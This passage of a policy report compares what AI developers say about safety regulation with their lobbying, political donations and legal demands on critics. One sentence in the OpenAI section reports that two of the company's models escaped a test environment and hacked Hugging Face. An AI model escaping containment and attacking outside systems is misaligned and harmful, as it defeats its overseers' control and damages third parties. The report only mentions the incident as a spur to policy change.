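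OpenAI then dropped its support for SB 3444 and endorsed SB 315, the bill with yearly independent audits. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* placed the switch in the weeks after employees had expressed disappointment about the liability bill, and cited no public reason from the company for giving up the liability shield. Without a public reason, the SB 3444 episode still counts as inconsistent with OpenAI's stated values. The endorsement of SB 315 is consistent with OpenAI's calls for strong safety standards, and it came early enough to matter, since OpenAI testified in May while senators were still amending the bill (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*).

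The company explained its next changes much better. In July Lehane warned states about "policy creep" beyond three common elements: a published safety framework, incident reports and audits. Two of OpenAI's own models then escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Five weeks after Lehane's warning, OpenAI asked California to go beyond the three elements. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

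In September Lehane endorsed four more California bills, admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and gave the recent jump in AI capabilities as the reason. One of the bills would set up a process for approving independent safety assessors. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI would rather have the federal government handle such assessments, and explained why it was backing the state bill anyway. These count as changes with an explanation, but they should count slightly less because the legislature had already passed all four bills and only the governor's signature was in doubt.

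The evidence does not show whether OpenAI's lobbying on New York's RAISE Act matched its stated position. OpenAI says it has supported the act, and a spokesperson told Munis that the company had worked with New York lawmakers on it. The Revolving Door Project says OpenAI helped weaken it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal of an audit rule from the act to months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, but does not say which companies asked for the removal. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing its requests for amendments.

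OpenAI's aim on preemption is still one national standard. Since 2025 it has mainly changed its view on how to achieve this and how strict the standard should be. Lehane calls the current approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt. The Revolving Door Project sees this as a fallback after full preemption failed, designed to get permissive laws passed in the largest states. That interpretation fits OpenAI's conduct in 2025 better than it fits the company's support for audits and monitoring in 2026.

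### Anthropic

Anthropic has a cleaner record on this test, though it too has asked legislators to weaken a safety bill. In July 2024 it said it would support SB 1047 only with amendments, including one that would greatly reduce the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. The amendments would still have left much of the bill in place, including requirements that developers test their models and write safety plans. Legislators made many of the changes. According to a news report on techyes, chief executive Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", which fell short of an endorsement.

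By 2026 Anthropic wanted stronger regulation than it had been willing to accept in 2024. In the post announcing its second donation to an advocacy group, Anthropic (2026) called for civil penalties, independent evaluation and a way for governments to slow or block the release of dangerous models. It explained the change by saying that capabilities were advancing so fast that transparency alone was no longer enough, but the post does not mention the company's earlier resistance to enforcement before harm had occurred.

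Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, days before the final vote, though it said it would prefer a federal law. The endorsement was consistent with its long-standing support for transparency rules. Anthropic was slower to support the RAISE Act. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark publicly criticised the bill as too broad and warned that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Anthropic welcomed the act in December, after Governor Kathy Hochul had agreed to sign a version closer to California's. The two statements do not conflict, because the bill had changed, but Anthropic gave its support when the outcome was nearly settled.

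Illinois offers clearer evidence of whether Anthropic's lobbying matches its stated values. The company opposed SB 3444, which its head of state government relations called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It instead backed SB 3261, which required published safety plans and incident reports and included child safety provisions. It later testified for SB 315.

Schweikert lists four parties whose requests shaped the amendments to SB 315: Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and the advocacy group Secure AI. Some changes tightened the bill, while others postponed a deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill creates no civil liability. The liability change probably doesn't contradict Anthropic's criticism of the liability shield in SB 3444. That bill would have taken away lawsuits that victims could otherwise bring, while the amended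 SB 315 adds no new ones. It is also unclear which party asked for which change.

*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Congress in June 2026 not to block state AI laws without first passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk. This matches Amodei's public opposition in 2025 to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Six days before Anthropic's statement, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group criticised the draft for doing too little about advanced AI. In July, OpenAI's Lehane called it a productive step with many provisions worth supporting. Both companies want a federal law, but Anthropic has set a public condition for accepting preemption of state laws.

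A later Senate draft is a more demanding test for both companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Those terms are close to what each company says it wants, so if either one lobbied against the draft, it should give the public a specific reason.

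### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four developers have said much less about individual state bills, so a short list of contradictions may only mean that a company has kept quiet.

Google asked the White House in March 2025 to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier AI, and it signed the EU code that summer. Both positions fit a preference for national and international rules over state ones. A July 2026 paper on international standards by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also fits this preference, and Lehane praised the paper. There is no obvious contradiction, but there are few positions on named bills to check.

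Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's own AI law. TechCrunch reported that Meta, like OpenAI, lobbied against SB 53. When the bill succeeded, a Meta spokesperson called it a positive step towards balanced regulation. If the report is right, Meta changed its position without explaining why. The goal of "balanced" regulation is also so vague that almost any lobbying would be consistent with it.

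Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed in 2023 that a new federal agency license powerful AI models. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year ban on state AI laws. The two positions are formally compatible, because the ban would not have stopped Congress from creating Smith's agency. But the ban contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones, so Microsoft has good reason to explain how it would serve the company's stated aim. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticised the ban, so a comparison of the company's statements with its lobbying needs to establish who is speaking for the company.

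xAI went to court. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and violate its right to free speech. The suit can look hypocritical, because Elon Musk had publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024. However, AB 2013 concerns training data and not catastrophic risk, and a company can sincerely want safety tests while guarding its data. xAI drew a similar line in Europe, where it signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU code. On these facts xAI is consistent, and in a lawsuit it has to state its reasons publicly.

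### When a trade association takes the other side

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 despite opposition from much of the industry's organised lobby. According to NYU's center, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. They called its audit rule premature because there were no certified auditors or settled safety standards. TechNet, another industry association, raised similar concerns in committee.

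A company that endorses a bill while paying an association to fight it can take public credit for its support and still benefit if the bill fails. The Erb Principles give companies a duty to correct mismatches between their stated positions and their associations' lobbying, and the UN Working Group advises companies to leave an association that crosses a red line. Most disagreements fall somewhere between these two cases.

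When a trade association lobbies against a member company's stated position, the company should first tell the legislators handling the bill, in writing and before they vote, that the association does not speak for it on this point. It should also ask the association to stay neutral, or at least to admit that its members disagree. Once a year it should publish its memberships, the share of its dues that funded lobbying, and any bill on which it and an association took opposite sides. Resigning makes sense if the association keeps working against something the company describes as central to its values. Shell resigned from a US refiners' association in 2019 over climate policy.

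A company need not resign from a trade association over a disagreement about one bill. Associations deal with dozens of issues, and if the dissenters leave, the remaining members may push the association further in the same direction. A developer that testifies for the bill under its own name has already taken the most important step, because legislators can see that the industry is divided.

Members that stay silent about their trade association's positions are a more common problem. Google and Meta have long belonged to both NetChoice and the CCIA. InfluenceMap would count the associations' positions in each company's relationship score. A similar rule would work here, with an association's position provisionally treated as the member's own until the member publicly disagrees. This gives companies a reason to state their disagreement, and a one-page public letter is enough. Attributing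 a position this way should count less against an ordinary member than against one with a seat on the association's board, and it does not prove that the member asked the association to take that position.

Even under this rule, the Illinois testimony does not make Google or Meta inconsistent. Google has openly preferred federal rules, and Meta did not commit to audits when it praised SB 53.

### Consistent self-interest

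A company can also pass the test by consistently lobbying for what suits its business. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one company in it, bends regulation to serve its own interests. The charge is that Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI to obtain rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot.

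The economic reasoning is sound, though limited. Safety staff, monitoring systems and review committees cost about as much for a small developer as for a large one, so they take a bigger share of the small developer's budget. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in an interview for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such costs could build a "moat" around established companies if SB 53 were toughened as OpenAI requested. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules and warned that early-stage teams often cannot absorb the costs that large firms can.

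Amodei replied that SB 53 spares companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This defeats the simplest version of the charge, because startups below that threshold avoid the law's heavier duties. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a startup coalition that opposed both RAISE and SB 315, told Illinois legislators that $500 million will not be much money as the industry grows. Kudon may be right about the growth, but a company with that much revenue can pay for an auditor.

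A subtler version of the charge still holds. Rules that formalise what Anthropic already does will cost it less than they cost a large rival with weaker safety practices. Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against distillation (training one model on another's outputs), both of which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic says these measures would keep democracies ahead in AI, and it may well believe this, but they would plainly benefit its business.

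Some of its other positions are harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, which would have protected it from the same lawsuits as OpenAI. The power to block dangerous models would apply to Anthropic's own releases. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Opposing it therefore risked little and earned good publicity for a company that markets itself as safety-focused. Stronger evidence would be support for a bill that is likely to pass and would burden Anthropic more than its rivals.

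Why a company supports a proposal is a separate question from whether the proposal is good. Kimura thought OpenAI's proposals might both protect the company from competition and be necessary, and the same could be true of Anthropic's.

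## Tracing political money that does not carry the company's name

The consistency test works on lobbying because a company's letters and lobbying reports bear its name. Much of the money that AI interests spent on the 2026 elections came instead from committees with names like Think Big or Jobs and Democracy. An assessor has to work through several sets of records to find out which developer, if any, backs such a committee, and each set stops at a different point along the money's path.

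### Where each trail stops

Federal lobbying reports are the easiest place to begin, though the figures here do not include election money. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025 and Alphabet spent $13.10 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Meta spent another $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the same quarter. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, bringing its half-year total above its spending for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

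To trace this money, an assessor turns to Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, where super PACs disclose their donors much more slowly than their large independent spending. PaidForPolitics' *Late money* explains that they must report such spending within 48 hours, or within 24 hours in the last 20 days before an election. By contrast, the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc.'s *FEC FORM 3X* (2026), which covers 15 October to 23 November, was filed on 3 December, a month after the vote. Voters could learn within a day or two which committee had paid for an advertisement, but they could not learn who had recently given it money until after the election.

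FEC records also don't show how money is spent after it leaves the federal system. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, sent $3 million to a Florida state committee in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). An assessor has to search Florida's records to find out how the committee spent it.

Party associations that help elect state officials, such as attorneys general, report their donors to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and anyone can read the reports. A 501(c)(4)'s IRS return omits donors' names and lists contractors only if they received more than $100,000 and were among the five highest paid.

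The last step is to look at whom a committee pays. Payments to vendors can show who designed a campaign and whether two supposedly separate groups share staff, if the committee names the firms that did the work.

### OpenAI and Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. Fortune (2025) described its plan as backing AI-friendly candidates in both parties and opposing politicians it saw as holding the industry back. The group says it supports candidates committed to a national framework for AI that creates jobs and protects users. It passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and to American Mission, which supports Republicans. A 501(c)(4) called Build American AI runs its issue campaigns.

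FEC filings list the super PACs' donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on those filings, showed in late November that the network had raised $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each on 12 September 2025. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that the couple had promised $50 million in total. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman later told staff there were no plans to give the second half.

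Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Seven months later, the FEC total was about $60 million lower. The Brockmans' unpaid $25 million may explain part of the gap if the group was counting pledges. Some of the rest may have gone directly to Build American AI, in which case no public record will show who gave it.

On 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that it had not donated to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, that it had no employee-funded PAC, and that it would be open about any change. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal. It also said that it does not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group speaks for it.

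The statement left out the role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Transformer reported that Lehane was among those who advised on creating Leading the Future, its partisan super PACs and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles also believe that he picked Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. OpenAI says Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" and has no current involvement. Lehane has told reporters that he gave Brockman only very general advice about political giving and disliked some of the group's tactics.

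Transformer also obtained text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. On 3 May Leamer wrote that four separate entities funded the project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". Leamer later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Vlasto and the other leader, Zac Moffatt, not with Leamer. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received OpenAI money, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

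These accounts may be less contradictory than they look. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave Build American AI $5 million in 2025. The super PAC raised $50.3 million that year, half of it from the Brockmans, so some of their money very probably reached the nonprofit even though they never donated to it. Leamer could have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. That reading fits both the FEC records and the denials, but it doesn't explain why Leamer thought *corporate* funders had a say. Build American AI could settle where the money came from by publishing its donors.

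On present evidence, an assessor should not record OpenAI as a funder of Leading the Future. The company and the group have both explicitly denied it, and the evidence against them is one person's text messages. Lehane's role is better established, because OpenAI confirms the core of it. A statement meant to answer questions about the company's links to the group should have mentioned that Lehane, its policy chief, had advised on setting the group up.

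Transformer reported that the group's positions later moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against Alex Bores, the act's sponsor. The year before, the two groups had run a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. The shift is weak evidence of control by OpenAI, since a group may follow a large donor's views, or the polls, without taking instructions from the donor's employer. Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, backs a coalition that opposed both bills.

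### Anthropic and Public First Action

On 12 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) founded by Republican and Democratic strategists to campaign for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) explained that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" and that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing such efforts. It did not mention that Public First Action could not spend the money on elections.

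In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using its donation to influence federal elections. Many news outlets had wrongly reported that Anthropic was paying for the super PACs tied to the group. Anthropic disclosed the restriction when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the federal law that prohibits government contractors from making political contributions. When it gave a second $20 million on 21 July, Anthropic said at once that neither gift could be used to influence a federal, state or local election.

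Anthropic disclosed the payment, its amount and its recipient, which is more than the law required. But its silence about the restriction was misleading, and it lasted two months while the press repeated the mistake. Transformer argues that the confusion helped Public First Action because politicians and other donors thought a rich company was behind its election spending. Disclosure failures don't usually exaggerate a company's political weight, but this one still left legislators with a false figure when they were deciding whether to fear a well-funded opponent.

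Public First Action has three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), and Defending Our Values (for Republicans). In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was spending heavily in support of Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). If the restriction held, none of that money was Anthropic's, and the public does not know whose it was because Anthropic is the nonprofit's only disclosed donor.

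The restricted gifts may have made that spending easier, since a bar on election use does not completely separate a donor from the recipient's election work. Lawyers have usually taken the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s political activity to mean that politics must make up less than half of its spending. Each dollar of Anthropic's money that Public First Action spends on public education therefore allows it to spend almost a dollar of someone else's on elections, so Anthropic's $40 million could in principle make room for nearly as much election spending funded by anonymous donors. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intended this, and the nonprofit's returns will eventually show how much of that room it used.

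*Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 16 July 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. Public First raised about $3.4 million that quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, the committee that was backing Bores. Most of Amodei's gift therefore probably went to that committee.

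Anthropic also has its own PAC. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that the company registered AnthroPAC on 3 April to give to candidates of both parties, using voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year each. Transformer's campaign finance tracker page *Anthropic* lists 384 contributions to AnthroPAC, totaling $360,074. Many large companies have such a PAC, and this one is easy to trace because it carries the company's name.

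The ban on contractors' contributions may also apply to OpenAI, which sells to the federal government. OpenAI presents its decision not to fund super PACs as a difference between itself and other technology companies, but the law may leave it little choice in federal races, depending on which of its legal entities holds the contracts. The ban does not cover executives who give their own money, which is one reason an assessor needs to look beyond the company's accounts.

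### What the two networks spent

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records published on 29 October. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

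Later filings change some of these figures. By late November, Citation Needed's tracker showed that Leading the Future's network had spent $37.3 million across 50 races, including $8.2 million against Bores. Subtracting that $8.2 million from Sledge's total leaves about $13 million spent in Bores's favour. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put Public First's support for Bores at about $15 million. On either figure, the side that wanted stronger regulation outspent its opponents in the most expensive AI race of the year.

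Both networks spent far less in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan, and had just over $20 million left at the end. In the general election, it spent the most to support Darline Graham, a Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race. Stan put this spending at $4.8 million on 5 November, and the later tracker total is $5.2 million. Public First had spent only $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's findings.

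Using a tracker published by White's newsletter, Stan reported that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a consistent figure. It put combined spending by crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto, leaving about $80 million from AI. It also found that most of the money in competitive races had backed losing candidates.

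The spending is just as relevant to a judgement of conduct when the candidates lose, because a donor who pays $25 million to shape Congress has made the same choice either way.

### Payments through Delaware companies

The public can identify most of Leading the Future's donors but few of the firms that work for it. On 5 May the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works for stricter campaign finance rules, filed an FEC complaint against American Mission and Think Big. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) says that each committee paid virtually all its money to a single company formed shortly after the committee itself.

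Both are Delaware companies. According to Bot Mutiny, by late October American Mission had reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. The second figure matches the total spent on Bores by coincidence. The payments covered advertising production, media placement, consulting and other services that campaigns normally buy from several firms.

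Federal law requires a committee to report whom it pays, but usually not the subcontractors that a genuine vendor hires. The complaint therefore depends on whether Summit Ridge and Lantern are real businesses that deal with the committees at arm's length. The Campaign Legal Center says they are shell companies meant to conceal the spending. Leading the Future has defended its practices as legal. In late October the FEC did not have enough commissioners to rule on the complaint, so the allegation remains untested.

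Even if the FEC eventually finds the arrangement lawful, it defeats the purpose of listing payees. An assessor cannot check whether the committees share a consultant with a developer or with Build American AI, which has admitted that an outside vendor ran anonymous social media accounts for it. The arrangement is Leading the Future's conduct, not OpenAI's, but Leading the Future's largest donors were well placed to ask for a list of vendors, and any of them could make one a condition of the next gift.

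### Meta's own committees

Meta put $65 million of company money into two committees, the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, the second of which has a name whose first four initials spell "META". AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) says the committees were meant to counter what Meta considered a flood of burdensome state AI bills. According to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an independent tracker, $45 million went to the national committee and $20 million to the California one.

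Two more committees have names that do not identify a company. Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats in Illinois and Forge the Future supports Republicans in Texas, according to Common Dreams. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*, a newsletter critical of the industry, says that Meta never announced several of its committees and that they became known only through federal filings.

Meta's public explanation is that a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatens American innovation and investment. Brian Rice, its vice-president of public policy, told Quartz that state lawmakers are uniquely positioned to keep the country ahead in technology.

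Meta's political money has been easier to trace than most of the other money in this section because the company itself is the donor and appears in the filings. Meta has given more of its own money to political committees than Anthropic has given to Public First Action, and Meta's money can go directly into campaigns. Meta loses credit because it left others to discover committees it funded, and because voters in Texas or Illinois cannot tell from the committees' names who is paying.

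### Gifts to the attorneys general who enforce the rules

State attorneys general enforce California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and several are investigating or suing AI companies. The Democratic Attorneys General Association (DAGA) and the Republican Attorneys General Association (RAGA) raise money to elect their parties' candidates for the office. Five large developers and Amazon gave the two associations more than $2 million between January 2025 and mid-2026, and others gave smaller sums. Moore traced the gifts through IRS filings in *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (2026).

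Google gave $250,000 each to the Republican Attorneys General Association (RAGA) and the Democratic Attorneys General Association (DAGA) in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta gave each $200,000. Anthropic gave RAGA $250,000 on 6 May, its first gift to either side. OpenAI has given DAGA $200,000 and RAGA $75,000 since April 2025, while Microsoft has given DAGA $52,500.

xAI gave only $25,000, but its gift has the strangest timing. The company was suing California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over the state's law on training data, and Bonta was investigating sexually explicit deepfakes made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. In March a judge refused to block the law while the case continued. On 4 May xAI made its first donation to DAGA, the association to which Bonta belongs.

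OpenAI made its first gift to DAGA in April 2025, when it needed two Democratic attorneys general, Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings, to approve its restructuring. They approved it that October, after pressing OpenAI for changes.

None of this is evidence of a bribe. The associations pool their money, so nobody can trace a gift to a particular attorney general, and companies in many industries routinely give to both parties. Investigations and lawsuits continued after the gifts. In June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general led by New York's Letitia James, a Democrat, subpoenaed OpenAI, and Florida's Republican attorney general sued it. Still, a company with a case pending before an attorney general gains little from a donation except access or goodwill, and it could easily wait to give until the case is over. Neither association answered Moore's request for comment, and Moore reports no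 explanation from the donors.

The gifts also complicate two public statements. OpenAI's 1 June list of political donations it had not made was accurate, because DAGA and RAGA are neither super PACs nor candidates' campaigns. But a reader would have concluded that OpenAI stayed out of election funding, when it had given $275,000 to associations that exist to win elections. Anthropic kept its money for Public First Action out of elections but gave $250,000 to RAGA. Transformer's tracker page for Anthropic lists only Public First Action under corporate donations, so an assessor who relied on it would miss that gift.

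### How the attribution rule changes the totals

Published totals often depend on attribution rules that readers cannot see. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups, without separating the three types of donor. Citation Needed's *Companies* attributes $199 million to 18 companies, including about $50 million (25%) to OpenAI. OpenAI says it gave nothing to super PACs. The most likely explanation is that the tracker attributes to OpenAI the $25 million the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future and the $25 million they gave to MAGA Inc.

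The totals below cover gifts since January 2025 to groups that campaign mainly on AI, plus the gifts to the attorneys general associations. They leave out lobbying, state ballot campaigns, and the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. Counting ballot campaigns would raise OpenAI's company total, because it funded a child-safety coalition.

| Attribution rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic, without money restricted from elections |
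|---|---|---|---|
| Company money only | $275,000 | $40.3 million | $250,000 |
| Plus top executives | $25.3 million | $41.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Plus groups an executive helped create | $81.1 million | $41.3 million | $1.3 million |

In the first row, Anthropic's political giving is about 146 times OpenAI's. In the second it is 1.6 times OpenAI's, and in the third OpenAI's total is twice Anthropic's. If the assessor counts only money that recipients may spend on elections, the two companies are almost level in the first row and OpenAI is far ahead in the others.

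Smaller choices about what to include also change the totals. Adding the gift to MAGA Inc. would raise OpenAI's total in the second row to $50.3 million, ahead of Anthropic's. The only employee gift included in Anthropic's total there is Amodei's $1 million, but Transformer lists $3.15 million from Anthropic employees to Public First. If all of that came from top executives, Anthropic's total would rise to $43.4 million.

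The wording of the third rule also favours Anthropic. Outside strategists founded Public First Action, so the rule adds nothing to Anthropic's total, although the company is the group's only known donor. Brad Carson, one of the group's leaders, said in April that it had more than $50 million, and Anthropic added $20 million in July. If the rule covered groups that a company mainly funds, it might attribute over $70 million to Anthropic, though nobody outside the group can tell what share of its money is Anthropic's.

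Counting only company money gives certainty and protects the right of executives to take part in politics as citizens. But a company can avoid this rule completely by leaving the giving to a rich founder. The third rule attributes too much money to the company. Lehane's advice did not give OpenAI control of Leading the Future, yet the rule would hold OpenAI responsible for $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm has backed opposition to bills that OpenAI supports.

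The second rule is the best of the three if an assessor applies it narrowly. A gift should count when the giver helps to run the company and the recipient campaigns mainly on the laws that govern it. An assessor should list such gifts separately from company money, because the evidence that the company is responsible for them is weaker. Brockman's gift to Leading the Future and Amodei's to Public First qualify, but the gift to MAGA Inc. does not, since that committee's purpose is much broader than AI. The assessment should also record an executive's role in creating a group, as a fact about influence with no dollar figure attached.

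The OECD's exemption for personal activity does not extend to people acting together, so it hardly fits either gift. Brockman pooled money with OpenAI's investors in a group that OpenAI's policy chief had advised on creating. Amodei gave to a super PAC tied to the nonprofit that Anthropic funds.

A company should be able to rebut the attribution by publicly disagreeing on the specific point, as it can with a trade association. OpenAI's statement that no outside group speaks for it was useful but too general. It did not mention the campaign against Bores, which was Leading the Future's most expensive effort and targeted the sponsor of a law that OpenAI says it supported. Anthropic has not published a comparable statement of where it differs from Public First Action, and it would need one if the group's super PACs backed a candidate for reasons Anthropic did not share.

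The executive rule is hardest to apply to xAI. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, supporting causes that had little to do with AI. Counting all such giving would make xAI the most political developer by a wide margin, but counting only gifts to groups that campaign mainly on AI could miss general gifts that also buy influence over AI policy. An assessor should list Musk's large general gifts next to the total but not include them in it.

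## Judging legal demands on critics: the OpenAI subpoenas

A lawsuit gives a company more direct power over its critics than election spending, which affects them only through voters. Either side in a US civil case can subpoena documents from people and organisations that are not part of it, and in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.

### The lawsuit behind the demands

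Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and later competed with it through xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, arguing that the company had abandoned its charitable mission by pursuing profit. While the suit was pending, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. The board unanimously rejected the offer in February 2025, according to the case history in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

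In April OpenAI (2025) countersued, calling the offer a "fake takeover bid" and asking the court to stop Musk's attacks and hold him responsible for the damage. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims on 12 August, as Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported. They gave OpenAI a legal reason to ask outsiders about Musk, since secret payments from him to its critics could have been evidence of the harassment it alleged. OpenAI also said that Musk had tried to enlist Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the bid, according to The Star's *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025). That explains why several of the demands mention Meta.

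In a federal case, a lawyer can issue a third-party subpoena without first asking a judge. The recipient may object in writing, and then does not have to hand over the disputed documents unless the other side persuades the judge to order it. The recipient may also ask the judge to quash (cancel) the subpoena. A small organisation usually has to find a lawyer before it learns about these options.

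### What OpenAI demanded

The first known recipients were Encode, the advocacy group that worked on SB 53, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates their two subpoenas to early August. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that a sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

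On 19 August a process server knocked at the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project. The watchdog had co-published a 50-page report on OpenAI's change from nonprofit to business. Johnston was travelling, so he received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for the organisation and one for him personally. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), a report for The Verge, lists five more recipients: the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

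OpenAI's subpoena to Encode contained nine requests, which thezvi transcribed after Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published them. Six concerned Musk, his associates or the takeover bid. The other three went much further, seeking the name of every Encode funder with the amount and date of each gift, every document about OpenAI's governance or structure, and every document about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI.

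The Midas Project's subpoena also asked for all its funders and everything it had on OpenAI's governance, but did not mention SB 53. LASST's subpoena reportedly covered two other California bills: SB 1047, the safety bill vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told Field that the foundation received a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, and then a request for everything connected to OpenAI's structure and governance.

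Encode objected and refused to hand over any documents, saying that Musk does not fund it. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection. Johnston's legal advice was that the requests were unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything, and by late October he had not done so. He remarked that if Musk was funding The Midas Project, he was being very thrifty. The group had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year.

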